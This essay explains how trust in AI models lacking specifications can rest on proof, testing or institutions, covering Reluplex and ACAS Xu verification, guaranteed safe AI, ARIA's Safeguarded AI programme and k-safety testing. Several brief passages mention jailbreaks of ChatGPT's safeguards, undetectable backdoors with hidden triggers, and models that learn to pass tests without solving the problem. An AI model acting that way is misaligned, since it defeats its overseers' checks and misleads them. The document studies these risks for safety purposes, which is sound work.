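# Justifying trust in AI models that have no specification: proof, testing and institutions

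## What correctness means for a program, and what a trained model lacks

Software verification means showing that a program meets its specification. A specification states precisely what a system must do, so people can use it to judge whether the system's behaviour is right or wrong. Programmers can verify a program in two ways, both of which require a specification. In testing, they run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the specification. In formal verification, they prove mathematically that the program meets the specification on every possible input.

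Most AI models have no specification. A learned model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers (weights) that a training procedure has fitted to data, rather than on rules that somebody wrote. Developers cannot precisely define tasks such as detecting pedestrians for a car or condensing a long report into a paragraph. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019), a study of safety-critical uses with automated driving as its example, lists the lack of a requirements specification as one characteristic of such models. Companies and public bodies still use these models, so they need another basis for relying on them.

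### A specification of two lines

A sorting routine takes a list of numbers and returns it in ascending order. Its specification fits in two lines:

1. Each item in the output is at least as large as the item before it.
2. The output is a permutation of the input: the same items, each occurring as often as before.

Those lines define exactly one right output for every input, including lists that nobody has ever sorted. A person can check whether an output is right without knowing how the routine works.

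The second line is easy to forget. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example to show that, with the first line alone, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list can be proved correct, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The proof compares the code only with the written specification, not with what the programmer wanted. The paper's benchmark contains 182 cases in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, that all pass verification even though the formal specification and the plain-English requirement disagree.

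Validation, which is separate from verification, means showing that a system serves the purpose people have for it, whatever its specification requires. Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025) illustrates this with a function that computes the next day's date in the Gregorian calendar. If the customer wanted the Hebrew calendar, the function passes verification but is useless to them.

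Testing also needs a way to decide whether an output is correct, which software engineers call a test oracle. The oracle may be a known answer, a person or a checking program. For sorting, a few lines of code can check that neighbouring items are in order and that the number of items is unchanged. Even with a perfect oracle, passing a thousand tests doesn't show that the program is correct on other inputs. Kästner's lecture *Model Quality 1* quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". A single wrong output still counts as a bug, so a date function that is right on 99 percent of dates is faulty.

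### How training produces a model

Training a pedestrian detector starts with a large set of street images in which people have marked the pedestrians. The model is a formula that turns the pixel values of an image into an answer, and the formula contains a great many weights. At first the weights are random and the answers worthless. A loss function turns the gap between each answer and the human mark into a number, large for a bad miss and near zero for a match. The training program calculates in which direction a small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this with further images many thousands of times. In symbols, it searches for weights w that make

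L(w) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

small, where xᵢ is one of n images, yᵢ the human mark on it, f(xᵢ; w) the model's answer and ℓ the loss on that single image. Afterwards the developers measure the model on images that they held back.

A model that summarises reports is trained in two stages. In the first, it reads ordinary text and computes probabilities for the next word, and the loss depends on the probability it gave to the word that actually followed. In the second, called post-training, developers score whole answers, using people's ratings or a checking program, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The finished weights contain no line that defines a pedestrian or a good summary.

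### Why neither the loss nor the data is the specification

The loss function cannot serve as the missing specification, even though it is precise and ranks answers. One of the inputs to ℓ is the human mark yᵢ, so it can score an answer only when the right answer has already been supplied, whereas the two lines about sorting need only the program's input and output. An image that a car's camera takes tomorrow has no mark, so its loss cannot be computed.

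Post-training is a partial exception, because some scoring programs can rate an answer that no person has seen. Their scores are still only a stand-in for a specification. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) describes correctness in this setting as relative to the checking program and its version. It notes that rule-based checkers sometimes reject answers equivalent to the right one, and that superficial cues can sway models that act as judges. Neither would count as a mistake if the score were the specification.

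High average accuracy can also hide failures on the cases that matter. Kästner notes that if one patient in 2,000 has cancer, a program that always answers "no cancer" is right about 99.9 percent of the time but misses every patient who has it.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) argue in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that training data cannot serve as a specification either, because a training set is necessarily incomplete and nobody can be sure that it covers the hazards. This safety standard for road vehicles assumes that engineers specify each component fully and then verify it. Training does not count as verification, because it fits the model to the training set, so the two agree by construction. In the extreme case, a model with enough free weights memorises every training image like a lookup table and scores perfectly on those images, but is no help with a new patient's image.

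A model can fit its data well because it has learned the wrong task. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) describes how, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, developers trained models to detect the disease in chest scans. They took their comparison scans from a collection of children's scans, so the models learned to tell adults from children. The models did well on that data, and a closer fit would only have made them better at the wrong task. Only someone who knew the models were meant to detect Covid-19 could have seen the error.

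Engineers can write a specification for a data set, such as which ages and weather conditions it must include and how many night scenes. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) proposes requiring such a specification for cars, and *Don't Blame the Model, Verify the Data* (2026) studies how well automated solvers can check data-quality properties. Such a check might have caught the missing adults before training began. But the specification covers only the data, and a model trained on data that meet it can still be wrong on the next image.

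Another option is to set a weaker requirement, such as that the detector miss at most one pedestrian in 10,000 on a given country's roads. This requirement is precise, and tests can provide evidence about whether the detector meets it, but someone must still be able to decide, image by image, what counts as a miss. Salay and colleagues add that even an accurate estimate of the error rate may differ from the rate a car experiences in operation.

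It may be impossible to specify how to recognise a pedestrian, however much effort goes into it. Salay and colleagues take this possibility seriously, because rules seem to capture human categories only in part, and examples have to supply the rest. Still, people can give the right answer for most street images without being able to state the rule. Summaries pose a different problem because two good summaries of the same report may share hardly a sentence, so there is no single right answer.

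### The world and the machine

*Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026), a keynote to software engineers, starts from Michael Jackson's 1995 distinction between the world, where people have needs, and the machine that serves them. The world side includes the need itself and the requirement, which describes the need but is only a proxy for it. The machine side includes the system and the code modules inside it, each with its own specification. Four correspondences have to hold among these things, and using the single word "correct" for all of them tends to blur the differences. Applying each correspondence to the two examples shows where the gap lies in the chain from need to code.

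| Correspondence | Sorting routine | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement fits the need | The user did want ascending order | The car must avoid people, including kinds of people the developers forgot |
| The system specification renders the requirement faithfully | Two lines, open to inspection | Nobody can write it in full |
| The system conforms to its specification | Tests and proof both apply | There is no full specification to compare with |
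| The code of each module is correct | Same question as the line above, since the routine is one module | Ordinary software runs the network, and programmers can test it as such |

According to Shaw, the second row is the hard one to check, even for ordinary software, because it requires knowledge of both sides. She retells an accident that Nancy Leveson described in 1986. The requirement for a computer that ran a chemical reactor was to keep all "controlled variables" unchanged after any fault. The computer had only just opened the catalyst valve when something went wrong. The engineers had used "controlled variables" to mean temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought it meant values in the software, such as the valve setting. The valve therefore stayed open and the reactor overheated. No proof about the code would have found this mistake, because the code did what the programmers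 thought the requirement meant.

Faulty data can break a system as badly as faulty code. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file, and 8.5 million Windows machines failed. In its first analysis, as Shaw paraphrases it, the company said it had validated the code in February and had released only data that night. Shaw argues that engineers check data less often than code. That habit is much more dangerous with a learned model, because nearly everything that distinguishes one model from another is in the weights, which are data.

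Shaw asks engineers to aim for "sufficient correctness" rather than try harder for full correctness. For each application, developers would decide which properties matter and how much confidence each one needs. They would ask for more confidence when failures are more serious and when people are less likely to notice one in time. They would then record each property with its value, source and credibility, in what Shaw calls credentials.

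### Fit in place of correctness

Kästner reaches a similar conclusion starting from models. When a model is claimed to be correct, he asks, "Correct with regard to what?" Without a specification, that question has no answer, so he advises against using the word "correct" for models, and against the term "model bug" too. He asks instead whether a model fits a purpose well enough, given that it will make mistakes, which makes judging a model a matter of validation. One wrong diagnosis in a test set does not disqualify a cancer model, whereas one wrong date would disqualify a date function. The accuracy a model needs also depends on its purpose. An accuracy of 99 percent may be excellent for a cancer prognosis and terrible for avoiding aircraft collisions, while 10 percent can be useful in drug discovery, where chemists are willing to look through many false leads.

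He concedes that one could call the trained model itself the specification, derived from data. The model would then be correct by definition, but that would not show whether it is useful.

Ordinary software rarely has a full formal specification either, as both Kästner and Shaw stress, and programmers get by with vague descriptions. But a programmer can usually settle a disputed output by consulting a source such as the tax code or the calendar, and can then write the rule down. The developers of a pedestrian detector can settle whether a disputed image shows a pedestrian, but they have no rule to write down afterwards.

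*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) still applies the word "bug" to neural networks, and defines it as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification. It can do this because it lists desirable properties separately instead of specifying the whole task. In one of its examples, changing each pixel in a photograph of a sloth by at most 0.0078 made a classifier label it a race car with more than 99 percent confidence. We can see that this is wrong without defining a sloth. Kästner's advice therefore holds for the task as a whole, but it is too strong for properties that have been stated.

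### Three situations that people confuse

The summarising model can easily seem both to have a specification and to lack one. Nobody has a specification for the quality of a summary as such. Readers can rate summaries, but they will disagree.

Some requirements for the same summary are easy to state precisely, such as a limit of 200 words. Such a requirement is a partial property, meaning that it covers one aspect of behaviour and leaves the rest open. Researchers have studied robustness most, the property that small, stated changes to an input do not change the output. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) finds that research on formally verifying learned models has largely kept to a narrow class of properties of this kind. Partial properties can be verified. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026), which concerns the sideways movement of ground in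 earthquakes, uses a solver that returns either a proof or a concrete counterexample. Without this verification, the developers would not have learned that retraining under a constraint repaired one of the stated properties but left three others violated.

The danger is reading too much into the result. Salay and colleagues suggest requiring that a pedestrian be less than 9 feet tall, which helps a car discard false detections. But a detector that never reports a pedestrian also satisfies this requirement, just as the empty list satisfied the first line about sorting.

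A guideline in ordinary language, such as "The summary should be helpful, identify the main points and be reasonably concise", covers far more of what people care about than a word limit does, but no solver can check it. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, count prompts and written rules of conduct for models as specifications, but ambiguous ones. They give the example of a user who asks how long it takes to get from Venice to Paris, meaning a drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas, and receives the flight time from Italy to France. They also distinguish a description of the task from a description of how to verify a solution. "Solve x³ − x = 0" provides both, since anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. A guideline describes the task loosely and mostly lacks a description of how to verify a solution, even when a developer titles the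 document a specification.

People hold four competing views on what could justify relying on a model that has no specification. Advocates of proof want developers to state as many properties as they can and prove that the model has them. Those who favour measurement would test and observe what a model does, how often and under which conditions, and trust it as far as the results support. Many safety engineers would leave the model unproven, check its outputs, and surround it with guards, which are simpler components that can override it. Advocates of institutions would base trust on organisations that examine a system, are accountable for it and can withdraw it.

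## The case for proving stated properties

Proofs cover every input, while tests cover only a sample. This difference matters most for systems that face attackers, because attackers search for the inputs that testers missed. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give ChatGPT as an example. Evaluators had examined it in detail for several months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could even build a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, that testers who don't know the trigger have no practical way to find.

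In the strongest version of the case for proof, engineers specify only some of the properties that matter most, such as "never tell an aircraft to carry on when another is heading straight for it", rather than the whole task. If they can't prove that the system has such a property, they can redesign the system until they can. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison supports theory in general more than proof, because bridge engineers calculate loads and add safety margins without proving theorems.

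### How a solver verifies a network

To a solver, a neural network is a long list of simple calculations. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant and applies an activation function to the result. In many networks that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU passes its input through unchanged when the input is positive ("on") and returns 0 when it is negative ("off"). *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that everything else in a ReLU network is linear and that standard algorithms handle linear constraints easily, so the difficulty in verification comes from the ReLUs.

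Developers write the allowed inputs, the network's calculations and the negation of the property as constraints. A solver then searches for an input that satisfies all of them, which would be a counterexample. If the solver can show that none exists, the property holds for every allowed input.

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, which both lie between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units and one output:

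- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y = h1 − h2

The property is that y is at least 0, so the solver looks for inputs that make y negative. It first propagates bounds through the layers, working out the lowest and highest value that each quantity could take:

- x1 + x2 lies in [0, 2], so h1 lies in [0, 2].
- x1 − x2 lies in [−1, 1], so h2 lies in [0, 1].
- y therefore lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0], which is [−1, 2].

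These bounds are correct, but they don't prove the property because the last interval includes negative numbers. In fact, y cannot reach −1. That would require h1 to be 0 while h2 is 1, but h1 is 0 only if both inputs are 0, and h2 is 1 only if x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. Interval arithmetic misses this conflict because it treats h1 and h2 as independent.

The bounds still save some work. Since x1 + x2 is never negative, the first ReLU never changes its input, and the solver can replace h1 with x1 + x2. Only the second ReLU can be either on or off, so the solver splits the problem there:

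- If x1 ≥ x2, the second ReLU is on and h2 = x1 − x2. Then y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which is at least 0.
- If x1 < x2, the second ReLU is off and h2 = 0. Then y = x1 + x2, which is at least 0.

The two cases cover all of the infinitely many allowed inputs, so the property holds for every one. Splitting works because the network computes a linear formula within each case. The solver has to use that formula in the first case, since intervals alone would still give [−1, 2].

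If the developers had required y to be at least 0.1, the solver would have returned a counterexample such as x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where h1 and h2 are both 1 and y is 0. The developers could confirm the failure by running the network on those numbers.

Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so n of them can produce 2ⁿ, which makes network size the main obstacle. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reduced the number of case splits by postponing them. Its solver extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints. It represents each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and lets them temporarily break the ReLU rule. It repairs values that are out of bounds, then pairs that break the rule, and splits on a pair only after repairing it five times. Tighter bounds often settled all the remaining ReLUs after the solver had split on about a tenth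 of them.

In a comparison with five existing solvers on eight simple queries, Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. The best of the other solvers solved three within the four-hour limit. Researchers still build on the method. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies it to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. ACAS Xu originally used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and its size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers trained 45 small networks to replace the table, which need less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered that insufficient because a network also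 produces outputs for all the points between the simulated ones.

Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. The system selects one of the 45 networks based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The network scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

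One property concerns an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Written as constraints, the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the intruder's bearing is within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, its heading differs from the aircraft's own by at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite), and the speeds are at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder. Under those conditions "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The full set of ten properties gave these results:

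| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Intruder ahead and moving away, but slower than the aircraft: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
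| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | Counterexample |
| Four properties that each require a particular advisory in one region | 1 each | All proved |

In total, 171 checks produced 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 timeouts. Checking the property about an intruder moving away took about five minutes per network, while checking one of the single-network properties took 50 hours.

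Katz and colleagues report that the 35 counterexamples in the second row were acceptable behaviour, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. In those cases the property was too strict. The counterexample after "weak left" was a real fault, a disagreement with the lookup table, but simulations had already revealed it. So the study's main gain was the 130 proofs, each of which covers a whole region that simulation could only have sampled. However, Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these results are not fully guaranteed, because the solver used floating-point arithmetic, which is subject to rounding errors.

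The task was unusually well suited to proving stated properties. The inputs are physical quantities with units, so an engineer can express "straight ahead and approaching" as a few inequalities, whereas no comparable inequalities on pixel values express "a pedestrian is ahead". The network can give only five answers, and the old table served as a reference for which one it should give. That table came from an explicit mathematical model of aircraft encounters, so much of the specification work was done before anyone trained a network.

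### Robustness as a formal property

Robustness suits images because researchers can state it without describing what an image shows. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to x and to every x′ for which

‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ

The left side is the largest change to any single input value. For a photograph, the condition means no pixel value changes by more than δ. A solver can check this property like any other, by searching the permitted neighbourhood for an input with a different label.

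Katz and colleagues tested five points on one ACAS Xu network, with five values of δ from 0.01 to 0.1. At three points they proved robustness for all five values. At the other two, the solver found a harmful change at δ = 0.05 but proved that none exists at 0.025. By repeatedly halving the gap between a δ proved safe and one found unsafe, developers can find the largest safe δ at a point to whatever precision they want.

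Local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of the chosen input. To cover all inputs at once, the solver has to compare two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and Katz and colleagues could do this only for small networks. Robustness also doesn't make the label right, since a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust.

### From outputs to outcomes

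None of the ten ACAS Xu properties states that aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. Whether they do depends on how both aircraft move after the advisory, which the network does not model. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier work on safe regions of flight to close this gap.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a general framework for such problems, which they call guaranteed safe AI. An AI system qualifies if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, either a proof or a limit on the probability of harm. A world model, a safety specification and a verifier together produce the guarantee.

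**The world model** is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. Without one, a verifier can only relate inputs to outputs, but people usually care about the effects of those outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models by how much safety each would provide. The lowest level has no explicit model, only assumptions implicit in the training data. Higher levels include, in ascending order, a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, causal models that human experts have fully audited, and models proven to faithfully simplify the laws of physics. The highest level needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world.

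People are the hardest thing to model. The world model can include a set of things a pedestrian might do, rather than a prediction of what she will do, and the verifier then has to show that the car is safe for each of them. This avoids the need for a detailed theory of human behaviour, but if the set is wide, standing still may be the only action that can be proved safe.

A guarantee also inherits the errors of its world model. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and somebody has proved that the system is safe for n steps according to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the system will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

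(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the chance of error is one in 10,000 per step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is about 90 percent. The system may therefore fail about one time in ten even if the proof is flawless.

**The safety specification** states which effects are acceptable, in terms that the world model defines. It can limit the probability of an effect or prohibit it outright, and Dalrymple and colleagues want public deliberation to determine how much risk it allows. Their scale of specifications starts with human judges' intuition, moves through natural-language rules that an AI system interprets and then hand-written formal rules for a few tractable properties, and ends with a complete encoding of everything people might want. The ACAS Xu properties would count as hand-written rules of limited scope.

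Specifying the whole system can be easier than specifying its parts, as Sanjit Seshia, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the paper, had argued earlier. For example, engineers can define a safe distance between a car and anything in front of it without defining a pedestrian. They can then work out which errors by the car's detector would break that rule, and concentrate on those.

**The verifier** supplies evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Improvised tests and standardised test suites give the weakest evidence. Automated tools that search for failures from outside the system give stronger evidence, and tools that also examine its internal states give stronger evidence still. Only the top three levels give the strong guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues want. At the lowest of these, the verifier can calculate how much of the range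 of possible situations it has not yet covered. The next level gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, which includes proofs that the probability is zero. The highest level gives proofs short enough for a person to read.

Critics object that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate models are possible. But such a system might predict the world well through billions of weights that no expert can audit, and the guarantee needs a model that people can trust.

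### Designing systems so that proof is possible

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further and propose changing what developers deploy. They expect neural networks to remain useful for discovering algorithms, but consider the inner workings of language models too messy to verify easily. In their plan, AI systems would find an algorithm, then write it as ordinary code with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a stated specification. George Necula proposed this kind of software, called proof-carrying code, in his 1998 thesis. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, secure hardware would refuse to run any program without such a proof.

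Under this plan, the deployed program would have a specification again, like the sorting routine. But someone must first turn what a network has learned into readable code. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a network compute, will make this possible. They concede that trained translators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to program, and that people can't yet extract what these networks have learned. For a pedestrian detector, the plan therefore assumes a solution to the problem that made engineers turn to training.

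The title of their paper calls provable safety "the only path" to controllable AI. The later paper they both signed with Dalrymple is more cautious and recommends a portfolio of methods that includes testing. It lists smaller projects that would be worthwhile even if the larger programme failed, each with a requirement that can be stated in one sentence. Examples include computers that provably admit only people with the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably work only within a permitted area.

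### Whether AI makes proof cheap

The practical objection to formal verification has always been the effort it takes. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of seL4, the small core of an operating system, which people fully verified with "gargantuan effort". Supporters now argue that AI removes this obstacle, because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of code are enough for a checker. An AI system can do the difficult search, and nobody has to trust it, since the checker rejects any invalid proof.

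Dalrymple makes a related point in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with the British public agency that funds his work. A model trained to write code that passes tests may learn to satisfy the tests without solving the problem. Doing this is much harder with a proof checker, because a proof has to cover every case. But the checker will still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, just as the empty list satisfied half of the sorting specification.

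Supporters also expect the cost per system to fall, because developers could reuse specifications and verification tools, whereas they have to repeat a thorough set of evaluations for every new model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this would make developers less tempted to cut corners.

Progress in automated proving makes the argument plausible. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5 percent of the theorems in the Metamath library in 2020, and that a Meta system reached 82.6 percent two years later. However, people had already proved those theorems, and Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that AI did not yet have all the abilities their plan required. The claim that verification now takes little effort is still a forecast. To support it, researchers would have to show that the total effort of verifying large, working systems has fallen, including the effort of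 writing specifications and checking that they are the right ones.

Making it easier to prove properties of code would not automatically make it easier to prove properties of trained networks. A language model can write a sorting routine in a form that is easy to verify, but the weights of an existing pedestrian detector are already fixed. Neural certificates are one way to use AI in the search for proofs about such systems. A certificate is a mathematical object whose existence guarantees a property, and the standard example is a Lyapunov function. Suppose a controller is meant to return a deviation x to 0. A Lyapunov function V(x) is 0 at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step until x reaches 0. If the controller halves x at each step, V(x) = x² works, because (x/2)² is less than x² unless x is already 0.

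Nobody may be able to write V by hand for a neural controller, so engineers train another network to serve as V. They then have to check that this network meets V's conditions in every state, which can require the same case splitting as the worked example. The method still needs a target that somebody can express in numbers, such as a stable frequency in a power grid.

### Safeguarded AI in late 2026

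The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into testing these ideas through Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed and first directed. ARIA's *Technical Area 2, Phase 2* (2025) describes the original plan, which was to contain frontier AI in a secure facility and use it to produce narrower AI applications with mathematical safety guarantees. The organisers also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through a verified "gatekeeper".

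They have since dropped much of this plan. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the selection of a team to develop the specialised AI systems. Dalrymple said in the interview that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems but let existing projects finish. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser.

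In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds the political reason that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on open-source tools that let many AI agents model systems and write proofs, with cybersecurity as the first application. It moved £18 million from the cancelled AI work into those tools. Ammann describes the programme's foundations as "a set of bets about a moving target". The programme is due to end in late 2027.

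By December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page listed eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million between them. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices, and ARIA presents them as a test of whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Success would show that AI can help people verify programs. It would be much weaker evidence that anyone can prove a general-purpose model behaves safely, which was closer to the original ambition.

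Security is a good place to start. Ammann cites an earlier American military research programme, HACMS, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. In its call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA argues that the attack surface is bounded because someone who attacks over a network can only send bits to code running on hardware. Engineers can describe the inputs in full, as they can with ACAS Xu. But the proofs also depend on the hardware behaving as the engineers assumed, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

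## The case for measuring behaviour

A test, unlike a proof, runs the program itself on a real machine, rounding errors included. Advocates of measurement study a learned model by experiment, much as pharmacologists study a new drug. They report how often something happens and under which conditions. For example, they might report that a detector missed 2 percent of pedestrians in daylight and 9 percent at night. A car maker could use this result to decide when the car may drive itself, even though it doesn't establish that the detector is correct.

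In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues against waiting for proof. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used software-testing library, and wants formal verification to remain one method among several. He objects that guaranteed safe AI relies on a world model, and somebody still has to show that the model matches the world, parts of which nobody understands. He would rather people listed the harms that worry them and asked directly why each one would or wouldn't happen.

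Hatfield-Dodds's example is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for DNA synthesisers, which he takes to require a proof that a sequence is harmless to people. He thinks such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The objection is weaker against a synthesiser that only has to refuse certain known pathogens, because engineers can list them. He also expects trained models to keep outperforming explicit, verified software at the tasks that suit machine learning best. If he is right, people will keep using some unverified models.

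### Reliability in place of proof

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) offers a philosophical basis for trusting results that nobody can retrace. It is about computer simulations and starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's concept of epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to a person who doesn't know all the steps that matter for justifying its result, either because she has no access to them or because she can't check them all in the time she has. Someone who understands the processor can account for every step of a program that prints "hello world", but no human could do this for most processes in scientific computing. Humphreys calls such processes essentially opaque.

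Scientists can't check every step of their simulations, but Durán and Formanek argue that they don't have to in order to trust them. They adapt reliabilism, the theory that people can have good grounds for a belief if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if they can't retrace that process. Most of us trust our eyesight on this basis. In their version, computational reliabilism, four sources of evidence can show that a computation is reliable: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge.

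Julian Newman holds that software is opaque only when it is poorly engineered. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because programmers deliberately hide the details of one layer from people who work on another. Newman's remedy of better-structured software would help little with a learned model anyway, because no programmer laid out the structure of its weights.

Durán and Formanek expect much of their argument to apply to other uses of computers if suitable methods exist. Some of their four sources apply better to learned models than others. A weather simulation contains equations that physicists have tested for other purposes, but nobody can point to such equations in the weights of a pedestrian detector. Full verification needs a specification, which these models lack. That leaves validation, robustness analysis and the track record, all of which people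 can establish by measurement. The track record is often short because developers now replace their leading models within months.

A process can also be reliable in one setting and unreliable in another. A detector might be reliable at finding pedestrians overall but unreliable at finding them at night in rain. Its reliability therefore depends on how the process is described, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right description the generality problem. Calling a model reliable means little without specifying the conditions.

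### Testing without a known answer

Testers can measure how often a model is right only if they can tell whether each answer is right. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described the oracle problem, which is that for some programs nobody has a practical way to decide whether an output is correct. Testers can check a pedestrian detector only on street images in which somebody has marked the pedestrians. A bank testing a model that screens loan applicants has a harder problem, because it never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid.

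Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by comparing outputs with each other. A tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should. If a database query returns 50 records, the same query with a looser condition must return at least 50, and the tester can check this without knowing which records are correct. The Hypothesis library also lets developers test without a specification. They state a property that should always hold, and the library searches for inputs that violate it.

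Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, express such relations as k-safety properties, where k is the number of runs needed to check the property once. Their main example is a model that decides on loans. Let f(x) be its decision on applicant x, and let x′ be the same applicant with a lower income. The property is:

if f(x) = deny, then f(x′) = deny

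Checking it takes two runs, so k is 2. Suppose the model refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 but accepts her when the tester lowers her income to £25,000. At least one decision must be wrong, although the test doesn't show which. Checking the rule that an applicant with no income should be refused takes only one run. Robustness is also a 2-safety property, because checking it means comparing the labels the model gives to an image and to a slightly altered copy.

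Christakis and colleagues wrote a small language, NOMOS, for stating these properties. Each specification has a condition on the inputs, some code that runs the model and a condition on the outputs. One property concerns models that predict whether offenders will reoffend. The testing program picks a person at random from the test data and makes a second version of their record with between 1 and 10 more felonies, discarding the pair if the new total exceeds 20. It runs the model on both records and reports a violation if the added felonies lowered the predicted risk.

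The method is harder to apply when a model acts in a random environment, such as a simulated moon landing, because a failure may be bad luck. Christakis and colleagues therefore had the model play 20 games, ten from one starting position and ten from an easier one, with the same random numbers in each pair of games. The model should win at least as often from the easier position.

They trained nine models on seven data sets, wrote 32 properties and ran 5,000 tests per property, repeating everything with ten random seeds. At least one model violated 26 of the 32. On the data about credit and reoffending, they trained both a neural network and a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The two failed in different places, as these average numbers of distinct violations show:

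| Property | Network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| More misdemeanours should not lower the predicted risk of reoffending | 620 | 0 |
| More prior offences should not lower that risk | 0.5 | 90 |
| A promotion should not make an applicant less likely to get credit | 48 | 0 |
| Asking for a larger sum should not make an applicant more likely to get it | 0 | 122 |

The accuracy of the two reoffending models, 74 percent for the network and 72 percent for the tree, does not indicate this. Another network, which read handwritten digits with 98 percent accuracy, sometimes misread a sharp image but read a blurred copy of it correctly.

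Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. A model that refuses every loan satisfies the income property, just as a detector that never reports a pedestrian satisfies the rule about height. In the experiment, six of the properties had no violations in any of the credit and reoffending models, but four of those six involved features that hardly ever affected the models' answers. The property itself may also be wrong, as with the collision-avoidance rule whose 35 counterexamples turned out to be acceptable behaviour.

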